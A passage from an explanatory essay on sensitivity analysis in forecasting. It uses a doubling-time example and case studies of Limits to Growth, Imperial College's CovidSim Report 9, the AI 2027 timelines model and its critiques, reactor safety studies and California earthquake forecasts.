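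A large model has too many combinations of inputs to list, so analysts estimate the indices from random samples. To estimate the index of one input, they run the model in pairs, using the same value of that input in both runs but drawing new values for all the others. If the shared input matters a lot, the two results will usually be close. The correlation between them over many pairs equals the first-order index, which would be 0.68 for the doubling time. With ten inputs and a sample of 1,000, a common version of this procedure takes 12,000 runs. That many runs would be easy for the doubling example but impossible for a climate model that takes weeks to run once.

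The shares also depend on which result the analyst chooses to explain. The minister in the doubling example cares less about the date than about whether the danger comes within five years. Two of the nine dates, years 3 and 5, meet that condition. If the result is a yes or no to that question, the doubling time accounts for 57% of the variance, the threshold for 14% and the interaction for 29%. The interaction is now the second-largest source because an early arrival requires both a short doubling time and a threshold that isn't high. The minister would have had little reason to worry about that combination if the analyst had calculated the index only for the date.

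### How researchers do it in practice

Saltelli and colleagues took the 20 most-cited papers on sensitivity analysis from 2012 to 2017 in each of 19 fields, and reviewed the 280 that remained after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. Researchers varied the inputs together in 41% of these papers and one at a time in 34%. The rest were unclear or contained no sensitivity analysis. Varying one input at a time is enough only if the model is linear, and just 7% of the papers used a model that was demonstrably linear.

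The review's abstract gives 42% as the share of papers that failed to explore the inputs properly. That figure apparently leaves out the unclear papers, although the percentages above would then give 45%. More than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology varied the inputs together, compared with about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. Rates were also quite low in earth and environmental science, which worried the reviewers because governments rely on large models from those fields. In medicine, researchers often ran many random combinations to find out how uncertain a result was, then went back to changing one input at a time and drawing a tornado chart to explain it, although they could have ranked the inputs using the runs they already had.

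In his UABDivulga article, Saltelli had put the share of faulty analyses at 96%. That figure came from a keyword search that counted an analysis as sound only if the paper named a known method, and that also picked up papers using "sensitivity analysis" to mean something else. The later review is more reliable because people read the papers, but it graded their methods without checking whether their conclusions were wrong. In the doubling example, changing one input at a time ranks the two inputs correctly even though it misses the extreme dates. So the share of papers with a false conclusion could be well below the 42% with an inadequate method.

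Some of the bad practice comes from lack of training, and some from convenience, because a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once. The review also gives a less innocent reason, from the economist Edward Leamer. Honestly varying every input may produce an embarrassingly wide range of results, and someone who has paid for a cost-benefit analysis may not want to hear that the project could bring large losses as well as large gains. Leamer thought this could tempt modellers to "massage" the uncertainty in the inputs until the result looked better.

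### The ranges decide the ranking

Massaging the inputs can change their ranking because the ranking depends on the range given to each. In the doubling example, a 1% change in either input changes the date by 1%, so neither is more important in the equation itself. The doubling time has the larger share only because the forecaster gave it a wider range. Its highest value is four times its lowest, compared with 2.3 times for the threshold.

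Overconfidence about an input makes that input look less important than it is. Suppose a more confident forecaster lets the doubling time vary only from nine months to 18 months, with one year still in the middle. The doubling time's share falls from 68% to 42%, and the threshold's rises from 25% to 54%. This forecaster would advise spending the research budget on the threshold. If the range was too narrow, the money would go to the wrong question, and nothing in the analysis would reveal the mistake.

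The weights matter less here. If the middle value of each input is twice as likely as either extreme, the shares are 70% and 24%, almost the same as before. A critic of the original analysis should therefore first ask where the half-year and two-year figures came from.

Razavi and colleagues similarly point out that in methods that measure the effect of small steps, the size of the step can profoundly change the result, and that analysts generally overlook this. For policy disputes, Saltelli and colleagues recommend "sensitivity auditing", in which someone checks whether the modellers have inflated or deflated the uncertainty to get the answer they want. They note that companies facing regulation tend to inflate it and regulators tend to deflate it.

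Another assumption is that the inputs are independent. Suppose instead that a short doubling time always comes with a low threshold and a long one with a high threshold. The only possible dates are then years 3, 10 and 28. Knowing either input is enough to know the date, so both have a first-order index of 100%, and it is impossible to say which matters more. Scenario planners deal with such dependence by changing related assumptions together. An analyst who samples each input separately will run many combinations that could never occur.

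### When the equation is wrong

Varying N and D can't show what would happen if the date were not N × D. That equation assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Growth might instead speed up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If D is the length of the first doubling, the danger then arrives after

T = D × (1 − 0.9^N) / 0.1

years. Growth might also slow down, with each doubling taking 10% longer than the last. With the same nine combinations of inputs, the three versions give these results:

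| | Central date | Range of dates | Share of D | Share of N | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% quicker | 6.5 | 2.3–15 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Constant doubling time | 10 | 3–28 | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| Each doubling 10% slower | 15.9 | 3.9–56 | 49% | 40% | 11% |

The central date more than doubles from the first row to the last, and the threshold goes from a minor input to one that matters nearly as much as the doubling time. Shares always add up to 100% of the uncertainty the analyst has included, so an analyst who used only the middle row would have made it look as if nothing else could matter. The Ditlevsens' interval for the Atlantic circulation had the same weakness.

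Analysts can partly fix this by treating the choice of equation as another input, as Razavi and colleagues allow. If the three versions above are equally likely, the doubling time accounts for 37% of the variance, the choice of equation for 21% and the threshold for 19%, with interactions making up the rest. The equation, which had no share in the original analysis, now matters more than the threshold. But this method covers only equations that someone has thought of, and equal weights are as hard to defend here as they were for the IPCC's scenarios.

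### Starting from the plan

An analyst can avoid some of these difficulties with robust decision making, which tests a plan instead of explaining a forecast. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed that planners ask which actions today would be consistent with their long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

Robust decision making can use the same thousands of random runs as an ordinary uncertainty analysis, as Lempert and colleagues explain in their essay on climate uncertainty. In an ordinary analysis, the analyst reports how probable each result is. In robust decision making, the analyst sorts the runs into those where the plan works and those where it fails, then looks for what the failures have in common. Those shared features define a scenario, and the planners look for a cheap way to protect against it.

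Suppose a government plans to start building a defence after three years. Building takes two years, so the plan fails if the danger arrives before year 5. The analyst draws 10,000 combinations of a threshold and a doubling time. The thresholds are spread evenly from 6 to 14 doublings, and the doubling times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from half a year to two years. The plan fails in about 840 of the combinations.

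All the failures have a doubling time under ten months and a threshold below ten doublings, so the scenario to plan for is fast growth towards a low threshold. The plan fails in slightly under half of the cases that fit this description. A stricter description, with a doubling time under seven and a half months and a threshold below eight doublings, fits only failures but leaves out half of them. The analyst has to choose between more false alarms and more missed failures.

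The scenario also suggests a remedy. If the doubling time is under ten months, the quantity will have grown more than fivefold after two years. The government could measure it then and start building a year early if it has grown that much. This would reduce failures from about 840 to about 250, but the government would also start early in about 3,100 cases where it didn't need to.

If an early start costs little, the government can adopt the new plan without agreeing on any probabilities. If it is expensive, somebody has to judge how likely such fast growth is, but people with quite different answers may still reach the same decision, as the councillors could in the lake example. In a climate study that Lempert and colleagues describe, the choice of near-term policy depended almost entirely on two uncertainties, how likely severe damage was and how likely the climate was to become highly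 variable.

The counts of 840 and 250 depend on how the analyst drew the cases, so neither is a probability. They also depend on the equation. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the original plan fails in about 3,300 of the 10,000 cases, about four times as many as under steady growth. Planners who tested only steady growth would have thought the plan far safer than it was. Analysts can reduce the risk of this mistake by including rival equations among the cases.

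The method suits problems where the past no longer predicts the future well. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) applies it to long-term water planning, because rainfall and river flows seem to be departing from recent experience.

### What to print with a table or a set of curves

Most readers will see one table or graph rather than the runs themselves, and whether they can use it depends largely on what the forecaster prints beside it. Official guidance calls for more than a list of influential inputs. A seminar by JRC (2010), the European Commission's research centre, quoted guidance that sensitivity analysis can show how the impacts of the options would change as key parameters vary, and how those parameters interact.

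It helps to start with the decision. In the doubling example, a measure that protects against arrival within five years is worth buying if the chance of such an arrival exceeds 10%. A table of dates leaves the minister to work out that chance. A table of the chance itself, calculated with the same lognormal curves as before, is more useful:

| Chance of arrival by year 5 | N = 6 | N = 10 | N = 14 |
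|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0.5 | 85% | 50% | 25% |
| D = 1 | 36% | 8% | 2% |
| D = 2 | 4% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Every figure in the top row is above 10%, so the minister should buy if the doubling time is half a year, and every figure in the bottom row is below 10%, so the minister should wait if it is two years. The threshold affects the decision only in the middle row. The minister should therefore pay for better measurements of the doubling time first, and for research on the threshold only if the doubling time proves to be about a year.

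Readers also need to know what the forecaster held fixed. All nine figures assume steady growth and a log-spread of 0.5, which determines how much the curves allow for luck. The central figure of 8% is just below the minister's limit, and a log-spread of 0.54 would raise it to 10%. The log-spread could therefore reverse the decision in the central case, even though it appears nowhere in the table. A forecaster who finds such an assumption should report the value used and the value that would change the decision.

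The forecaster should also explain how the ranges were chosen. Half a year and two years might be the fastest and slowest growth anyone has measured, or the ends of one expert's 80% interval. In the second case, there is a 20% chance that the true value lies outside the table's range, so readers shouldn't take year 3 and year 28 as limits. The forecaster should also say whether the cases have probabilities, so that nobody mistakes a count of cells for a probability.

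All this fits in a short caption:

> We estimate the chance that the danger arrives within five years. We vary the doubling time from half a year to two years, based on the fastest and slowest growth on record, and the threshold from 6 to 14 doublings, the lowest and highest of five expert guesses. We assume steady growth and a log-spread of 0.5, and we don't assign probabilities to the cases. The measure is worth buying if the chance is above 10%.

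Overlaid curves need the same information but have less room for it. Each curve should be labelled with its doubling time, because labels such as "fast", "medium" and "slow" hide what differs between them. A vertical line at year 5 and a horizontal one at 10% would show which curves call for buying the measure. The forecaster can draw the three curves for the doubling time and describe the effect of the threshold in a note, for example that a threshold of six doublings raises the middle curve's chance of arrival by year 5 from 8% to 36%.

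## What happened when catastrophe models were tested for sensitivity

Few forecasters state beside a table or graph what the result depends on, so other people often have to find out later. They have done this for a 1972 model of the world's resources, the Covid-19 model that influenced British policy in March 2020, and the model of AI progress published with *AI 2027*. In each case they found that the results depended heavily on assumptions the modellers had barely tested, which weakened some conclusions much more than others.

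### The Limits to Growth

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues (1972) wrote *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome. Their computer model, World3, linked population, industry, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. In the model, factories produce what farms and people need, but they use up resources and create pollution, which reduces harvests and shortens lives. Each run began in 1900 and ended in 2100.

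The book showed each run as a set of curves on one graph. The team left the numbers off the vertical axis because it wanted readers to look at the shapes of the curves and not at exact values. In the "standard run", which assumed no great change in policy, resources became so expensive to extract during the 21st century that industry collapsed, and population fell after it. The team then changed the assumptions and ran the model again:

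| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Almost unlimited resources, thanks to nuclear power | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut by three-quarters | Shortage of food |
| The same, with farm yields doubled as well | Pollution |
| Policies that halt the growth of population and industry | The policies themselves, without a collapse |

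Growth led to collapse in every run but the last, so the result looked very robust. But the technological improvements happened only once, while growth continued. Cutting pollution per unit of output by three-quarters makes up for only two doublings of output, which take about 35 years if output grows by 4% a year.

The book's own example of chromium shows the same effect. If known reserves would last S years at the present rate of use, and use grows at a rate g, they will last

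T = ln(1 + gS) / g

years. Chromium reserves would have lasted 420 years at the 1970 rate of use, but only 95 years with use growing by 2.6% a year. Five times the reserves would have lasted 154 years. A huge error in the geological data would therefore have changed the date fairly little, because steady growth soon uses up almost any fixed stock.

Cole, Freeman and colleagues at the University of Sussex questioned that assumption in *Thinking about the Future* (1973). They found that if technology kept improving by a percent or two a year in the model, this could delay the collapse for a long time or prevent it. The chromium formula shows why. If manufacturers needed 2% less chromium each year for the same goods, use would grow by only about 0.6% a year and the reserves would last about 210 years. If they needed 3% less, use would shrink by 0.4% a year. All future use would then add up to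 about 250 years' worth at the 1970 rate, so the reserves would never run out.

The Meadows team replied that the Sussex group had assumed endless improvement without costs or delays. The objection was reasonable, but the team's own runs had assumed that improvement soon stops. No one could tell from data up to 1970 which assumption would hold for another century, and the forecast depended largely on which one was used.

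In *Parameter sensitivity of the 'Limits to Growth' world model*, Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) found that changing three of the model's assumptions about industry by 10% each, from 1975 onwards, removed the collapse in population. The original modellers had maintained that the general shape of the curves did not depend on exact values.

A simplified version of the investment equation shows how such small changes can matter so much. In World3, industry needs capital worth three years of output, the capital lasts 14 years on average, and people consume 43% of output. Suppose farming and services take another 22%, which leaves 35% to reinvest in industry. Industrial capital then grows each year by

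0.35/3 − 1/14 = 4.5%

Growth falls to 1.4% if industry needs 10% more capital, people consume 10% more, and capital wears out 10% sooner. Any one of these changes alone would leave growth above 3%, so changing one input at a time would have shown only part of the effect. Growth is the small difference between two larger numbers, investment and wear, so modest errors in both can change it threefold.

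Such changes amount to slower industrial growth, which the Meadows team recommended. The finding therefore weakens the claim that the world was heading for collapse, but it is hardly evidence against their recommendation.

Later comparisons with data have not settled the matter. Graham Turner (2008), in *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality*, found that data for 1970 to 2000 matched the standard run better than the runs with strong technology or a deliberate halt to growth. Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared newer data with a later version of World3. The closest matches were a run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, in which the decline is much milder. These runs stay close together until about 2020. A good match up to then shows that the model describes growth fairly well, but it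 is weak evidence of when growth will stop or whether a collapse will follow.

### Imperial College's Report 9

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Report 9* on 16 March 2020. Their model, CovidSim, simulates individual people who infect one another at home, at school or university, at work and in the wider community. It can also simulate measures such as isolating suspected cases, quarantining their households, closing schools and keeping everyone further apart.

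The report's tables showed how the results changed with the reproduction number (the number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune), which ranged from 2.0 to 2.6, and with different combinations of measures. They also showed the effect of waiting longer before closing schools and imposing social distancing, which the government would do once new intensive-care cases reached a trigger of between 60 and 400 a week. With a reproduction number of 2.4, the model gave 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything, and 8,700 with all four measures and the lowest trigger.

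Such a table clearly shows how deaths depend on the virus and the policy. But each cell contained one number, so readers could not tell how much it depended on the model's other inputs. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues set out to measure that dependence in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (2021).

Edeling and colleagues counted 940 inputs. Many were irrelevant, such as those for vaccination, and the Imperial team helped them decide which of the rest were worth testing. They tried 60 in preliminary tests and kept the 19 that had a noticeable effect. They gave each a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value in the range as equally likely. Testing every combination of just one high and one low value for each input would have taken more than half a million runs. They instead used a method that concentrates on the inputs that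 turn out to matter and needed 3,000 runs for each scenario.

They tested two scenarios from the report, both with all four measures. In the strict one, the reproduction number was 2.4 and the government closed schools and imposed distancing at 60 weekly intensive-care cases, then relaxed at 15. In the lax one, the reproduction number was 2.6 and the limits were 400 and 300. The table gives each spread as a percentage of the average:

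| | Strict scenario | Lax scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread of the inputs | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Spread of predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Amplification | 3.13 times | 1.99 times |
| Variance due to the three main inputs | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance due to all 19 inputs, each acting alone | just under 80% | about 90% |

The variance shares come from Sobol indices. The three main inputs were how far social distancing reduced contacts, how long it took to start isolating cases, and the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The last mattered most at the start, but only briefly. The first two depended on how people and officials would behave under measures that Britain had not yet tried, so nobody could have measured them well in March 2020.

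The amplification factor compares the spread of the result with the average spread of a single input, so it tends to rise with the number of inputs. A model that simply multiplied 19 independent inputs with this spread would amplify it about five times. The factor is therefore less alarming than it sounds, especially in the paper's abstract, which describes uncertainty as magnified "by up to 300%". The predicted deaths are a more useful result. In the strict scenario, the average was almost double the report's 8,700, and a few combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many. In the lax scenario, a single run with the report's inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but other plausible inputs reached that number in under 200.

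Britain's actual deaths rose sooner and higher than even these wide ranges allowed, partly because the epidemic had apparently begun earlier than the report assumed. Edeling and colleagues kept the reproduction number and the triggers fixed within each scenario, and they could not test processes missing from the code. They conclude that testing the inputs is not enough, because the scenario and the structure of the model also matter.

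The Imperial team cooperated with the test, and Ferguson answered the researchers' questions. Edeling and colleagues also defended *Report 9*, arguing that it had not claimed its inputs would match the death count in the following months. They said its main messages were that the country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous.

Those messages hold up fairly well under the test. Six times 8,700 is about 52,000 deaths, roughly a tenth of the 510,000 expected without any measures. With the report's other reproduction numbers, estimated deaths without measures ranged from 410,000 to 550,000, so a minister who distrusted the exact figures still had good reason to act.

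This comparison is incomplete because both of the tested scenarios included all four measures. A better test would run every combination of inputs with and without the measures and compare the results. It could also show which measures to choose. The report's case for any particular package was much weaker than its case for acting. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice et al., 2020) used CovidSim and found that adding school closures to some other measures could eventually lead to more deaths, because it postponed infections until after the measures ended.

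### The timelines model behind AI 2027

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two methods extends METR's measurements of AI's time horizon. An 80% time horizon of one hour means AI succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

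The horizon stood at 15 minutes in March 2025, and Jurkovic and Lifland estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months of working time, which would take about 10 doublings. Lifland thought it would need ten years, or about 16 doublings. They ran the forecast thousands of times with most of the inputs drawn at random, and published the median and 80% interval of the resulting dates. Both medians fell in 2027. Jurkovic's interval ran from 2025 to 2033, and Lifland's from 2025 to 2039.

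It is odd that two people whose thresholds differ by a factor of 80 should arrive at the same year. Much of the explanation lies in the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, even without help from AI. This is the accelerating version of the doubling example, in which n doublings take D(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months, where D is the length of the first doubling and r is 0.9 if each is 10% quicker. However large n becomes, the total can never exceed D/(1 − r), which is 45 months when D is 4.5 and r is 0.9. After that the equation gives an infinite time horizon. The thresholds in the doubling example were too low to make this obvious. The next table gives the time in months for the three curves that Lifland and Jurkovic used, before any adjustments:

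| Doublings needed | Each 10% quicker | Constant | Each 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Jurkovic) | 29 | 45 | 72 |
| 16 (Lifland) | 37 | 72 | 162 |
| 40 | 44 | 180 | 1,992 |

On the accelerating curve, Lifland's much higher threshold delays the date by only eight months. Forty doublings, which multiply the horizon by about a trillion, take seven months more.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal, makes it a central objection that the model's forecast barely depends on its starting point. A Reddit user had started the simulation with an AI that could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds, instead of 15 minutes, and the most probable date for superhuman coders was still the middle of 2026. No sensible forecaster would expect superhuman coders within two years of such an AI.

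The median in that test did move, to 2035. The extra doublings add many years when each takes 4.5 months, but very little time on the accelerating curve, which produced the early peak. The starting point therefore hardly changed the most probable date but did change the forecast as a whole, so both the mode and the median are needed to see its effect.

The date depended much more on r, which determines where the curve ends. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, 16 doublings take 50 months, and if each takes 15% less, they take 28. titotal complained that Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed the reduction at exactly 10% in every simulation that used the curve, without explaining the choice. They had varied the threshold, but it has little effect on this curve.

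METR's data could not determine the shape of the curve either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other reached a horizon of only a few months. titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend by weighting the data points differently. The earliest reached both forecasters' thresholds in mid-2026. METR's simple exponential trend reached them in 2031 and 2035, and a curve that levelled off never did.

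Another objection concerned Lifland and Jurkovic's assumption that AI would increasingly speed up research as it approached the superhuman coder, even in the simulations labelled "exponential". titotal tested this part of the model without needing future data by running it backwards. The model put the pace of research in 2022 at about 0.6 of the reference speed, compared with 1.1 in 2025. Yet Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

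### The authors' reply and corrections

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve and agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent a typical run. But they still considered superhuman coders by the end of 2027 a serious possibility. An updated version of the model put the chance at about 25% to 40%. Lifland thought that someone who ruled out the built-in acceleration but accepted the other assumptions should still put it above 10%.

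On their page, Lifland and Jurkovic answer the nanosecond test by saying that the chance of acceleration should depend on the starting horizon. Lifland finds the arguments for acceleration stronger for long tasks, so anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should lower that chance. This is a fair answer to an absurd input, but the original code left the chance unchanged when the starting horizon was shorter. The May 2025 version made acceleration more likely to begin as the horizon grew.

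Lifland also preferred the second method, which depends less on the curve. It starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds estimates of the time needed to handle larger codebases, vaguer instructions and other difficulties of real work. titotal criticised this method too, because the page showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores but the simulations used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. The fitted curve put the milestone around 2026, whereas Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland answered that the fit had informed his judgement and that forecasters should be free to adjust for things the data leave out. Forecasters should have that freedom, but readers need to know when a range comes from judgement.

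The May update moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 under the simpler method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the other. According to his table of the changes, most of the 18-month delay in the simpler method came from allowing for software improvements becoming harder to find, which added 13 months. Changing when acceleration begins added five months, and letting the 10% reduction vary added only one.

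That last figure can be consistent with titotal's claim that the reduction is one of the most influential inputs in the model. A wider range for r makes some simulations earlier and others later, so the spread of dates can grow while the median stays the same. With 16 doublings, for instance, different values of r can give dates from 28 to 50 months, with 37 still near the middle. A list of effects on the median can therefore hide how influential an input is.

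The team later found a bug in its calculation of how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. If the speed-up is 1.1 today and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, the model should have used 1.87 at the halfway point, but it used 3.06. The bug had made the median forecast about nine months too early. Varying the inputs would not have revealed it, because every run contained the same error.

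### A model whose inputs readers can change

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. The new model estimates when AI will automate coding, then when AI will match the best researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally how fast AI will improve once it no longer needs human researchers. It includes limits that the old model left out, such as the computing power available for experiments. Readers can change the inputs on a website and see how the forecast dates change. This is close to a full sensitivity analysis, although readers have to run it themselves and can change only what the modellers included.

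With every input at its median, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the accelerating version of the old one. The group gave a rough account of the difference:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
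| Including the computing power needed for experiments | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the delay came from measurements showing that the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from rethinking how AI research works. The group says that improving the model changed its views more than new evidence did, and that many of the inputs are intuitive guesses.

The shape of the curve still mattered. When Kokotajlo replaced acceleration with steady exponential growth and kept his other inputs, his forecast for the automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent years brought it forward to 2030. He preferred acceleration because, in theory, AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, but he said he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend.

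By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added two other ways of estimating when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. It gave the most weight to the first, partly because the result depends less on acceleration. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three people had worked separately.

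METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers an outside check on the AI Futures Model, using eight parameters instead of 33. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, if computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. A forecast of the early 2030s therefore doesn't require most of the larger model's complexity. But both models extend recent trends, so their forecasts will be too early if those trends stop.

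The guess of 2027 may still prove to be a good one. If the group's forecasts of November 2026 turn out to be right, the original date will have been close, though mostly for reasons other than the accelerating curve.

### Telling a robust result from a forced one

A forecast can stay the same when its inputs change because of how the model is built. *The Limits to Growth* kept producing collapses because growth compounded and most improvements did not. The early peak in the AI 2027 model remained when the starting horizon was made 60 billion times shorter, because the equation fit any number of doublings into 45 months. Trying an absurd input is a good way to find such cases. If the date still hardly moves, the stability comes from the equation, and the next step is to try another equation that fits the same data.

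This would have worked in 1972, since the Sussex group needed to change only the assumption about technology to get a different forecast. It also works for the doubling example, where the threshold matters far more if growth slows than if it accelerates.

A decision can hold up even when the forecast date depends heavily on the assumptions. In the doubling example, a policy that doubles the doubling time also doubles the time until the danger arrives in all nine cells of the table, even though the dates run from year 3 to year 28. A minister can therefore rely on the policy to delay the danger without knowing which date is right. The length of the delay varies as much as the dates do, so whether the policy is worthwhile is a separate question.

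The minister who would pay for protection above a 10% chance could likewise have accepted much of titotal's critique and still paid. Without built-in acceleration, Lifland's estimate of the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 was still above 10%. But that estimate kept the model's other assumptions. A minister who also accepted titotal's doubts about how much AI speeds up research might have put the chance below 10% and waited.

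Other decisions need an accurate number. Edeling and colleagues give the example of intensive-care beds, where a single run may predict that demand stays below the number available, even though runs with other plausible inputs would predict a shortage. The evidence that Britain should act in March 2020 was strong enough even if the predicted deaths were badly wrong. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare could not tolerate errors that large and would have needed to see the whole range of predictions.

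## Merging rival models into one curve or keeping them apart

Running one model thousands of times shows how far its predictions can vary, but experts who disagree often use different models. A forecaster can weight the models and average them into a mixture, or draw a separate curve for each. Merging can hide disagreement, as in the doubling example, where models that gave 50%, 8% and 0.3% were combined into a single figure of 20%. Reactor engineers, seismologists, climate scientists and AI forecasters have all faced this choice and have made it differently.

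### Reactor accidents: from one line to 200 curves

An exceedance curve shows, for each size of loss, how often a loss at least that large is expected. Such curves were the main display in the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's predecessor had commissioned the study. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official at the predecessor agency named Hanauer asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

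No reactor of the kind studied had ever melted its fuel, so the team couldn't count accidents. It started instead from failures such as a burst pipe and followed what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. To estimate how often a system would fail, it combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. This gave one core melt in every 20,000 years of running a reactor. The team then combined different releases of radioactivity with different weather and numbers of people nearby, in 140,000 combinations, to estimate the deaths:

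| Deaths soon after the accident | Chance per year, one plant | Chance per year, 100 plants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The summary showed the last column as a single line, on the same axes as lines for plane crashes, fires, dam failures, earthquakes and hurricanes. The nuclear line lay far below nearly all of them, at about the level of meteorites. A note under the graph gave the uncertainty as a factor of five either way in the probabilities and a factor of four in the deaths. The one-in-a-million figure could therefore be between one in 200,000 and one in 5 million, a range readers had to calculate themselves. The line also left out delayed deaths. Elsewhere the summary estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor each year would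 cause 170 cancers a year at first, with most cases spread over a few decades.

The NRC asked seven scientists and engineers, some of them earlier critics of the study and some defenders, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They could not say by how much, or whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The study had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made reactors look more dangerous than they were, but it had also dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, which made them look safer.

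Shared causes matter because reactors rely on backups. If two pumps each fail independently once in 1,000 demands, both fail once in a million. But if 1% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire, both fail about 11 times in a million.

Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, only that it had understated the uncertainty. But for anyone who acts on expected losses, more uncertainty can mean more risk. If the uncertainty is lognormal and the factor of five marks the 5th and 95th percentiles, the mean frequency is 1.6 times the median. If the factor should have been 25, the mean is 6.8 times the median, even though the median is unchanged.

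People on the industry's side agreed that the error bars were too small but thought the estimate was too high. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, written by the contractor Science Applications, estimated that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13 and the mean too high by a factor of 12. Operating experience could hardly settle the question, since Lewis and colleagues counted some 300 reactor-years with the largest commercial reactors. Even if melts came once every 100 reactor-years on average, 200 times as often as the study estimated, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

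In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If melts happened on average once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one in the first 400 was about 2%. The accident was therefore evidence against the estimated frequency of melts, but it provided almost no evidence about the curve for deaths because it released little radioactivity.

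The NRC's next large study, which covered five plants and appeared in 1990 as NUREG-1150, replaced single best estimates with probability distributions. Where data were lacking, panels of experts supplied the distributions, and the analysts usually averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights. They then drew one value from each distribution, calculated a complete exceedance curve, and repeated this with new values. For the Surry plant in Virginia, a graph in the NRC's appendix reduces 200 such curves to four, which show the mean, the median, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 200 frequencies at each number of deaths.

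This graph shows luck and ignorance separately. The slope of each curve reflects luck, such as which way the wind blows on the day, and the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile curves reflects what the experts didn't know. The *Reactor Safety Study* had plotted the effect of luck but mentioned the experts' uncertainty only in a note.

The NRC warns in the main volume that any one of the four measures can mislead. A few very high results can dominate the mean, which could change by a factor of two if the analysts drew a new sample. Taylor (1991), in *Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3*, summarised the reviews of an earlier draft. One committee thought the choice between mean and median depended on the question, and that for some questions neither was suitable. Another welcomed the careful interviews with experts but objected that "with insufficient information there can be no experts".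 It also pointed out that the spread left out uncertainty about how radioactivity would travel and harm people after leaving the plant, because the schedule left no time to include it.

The analysts averaged the experts' answers to each question before calculating the four curves, so the curves don't show who disagreed with whom, and the 95th percentile curve isn't the view of the most worried expert. The individual answers were in the supporting reports, but few people who saw the graph would have looked for them there.

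### California earthquakes: 1,440 versions of one forecast

Seismologists set out their rival assumptions in a logic tree. Each fork is a question on which experts disagree, and each branch is one answer to it. Every branch has a weight, and the weights at a fork add up to one. A path from the trunk to a tip is a complete model, and its weight is the product of the weights along it.

The third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, UCERF3, which Edward Field and colleagues published from 2013, has seven forks with more than one branch. They ask which faults exist (two answers), how fast the faults slip (four), how an earthquake's size depends on the area that breaks (five), how slip varies along the break (two), how many earthquakes California has altogether (three), how large they can get away from known faults (three) and where those occur (two):

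2 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 models

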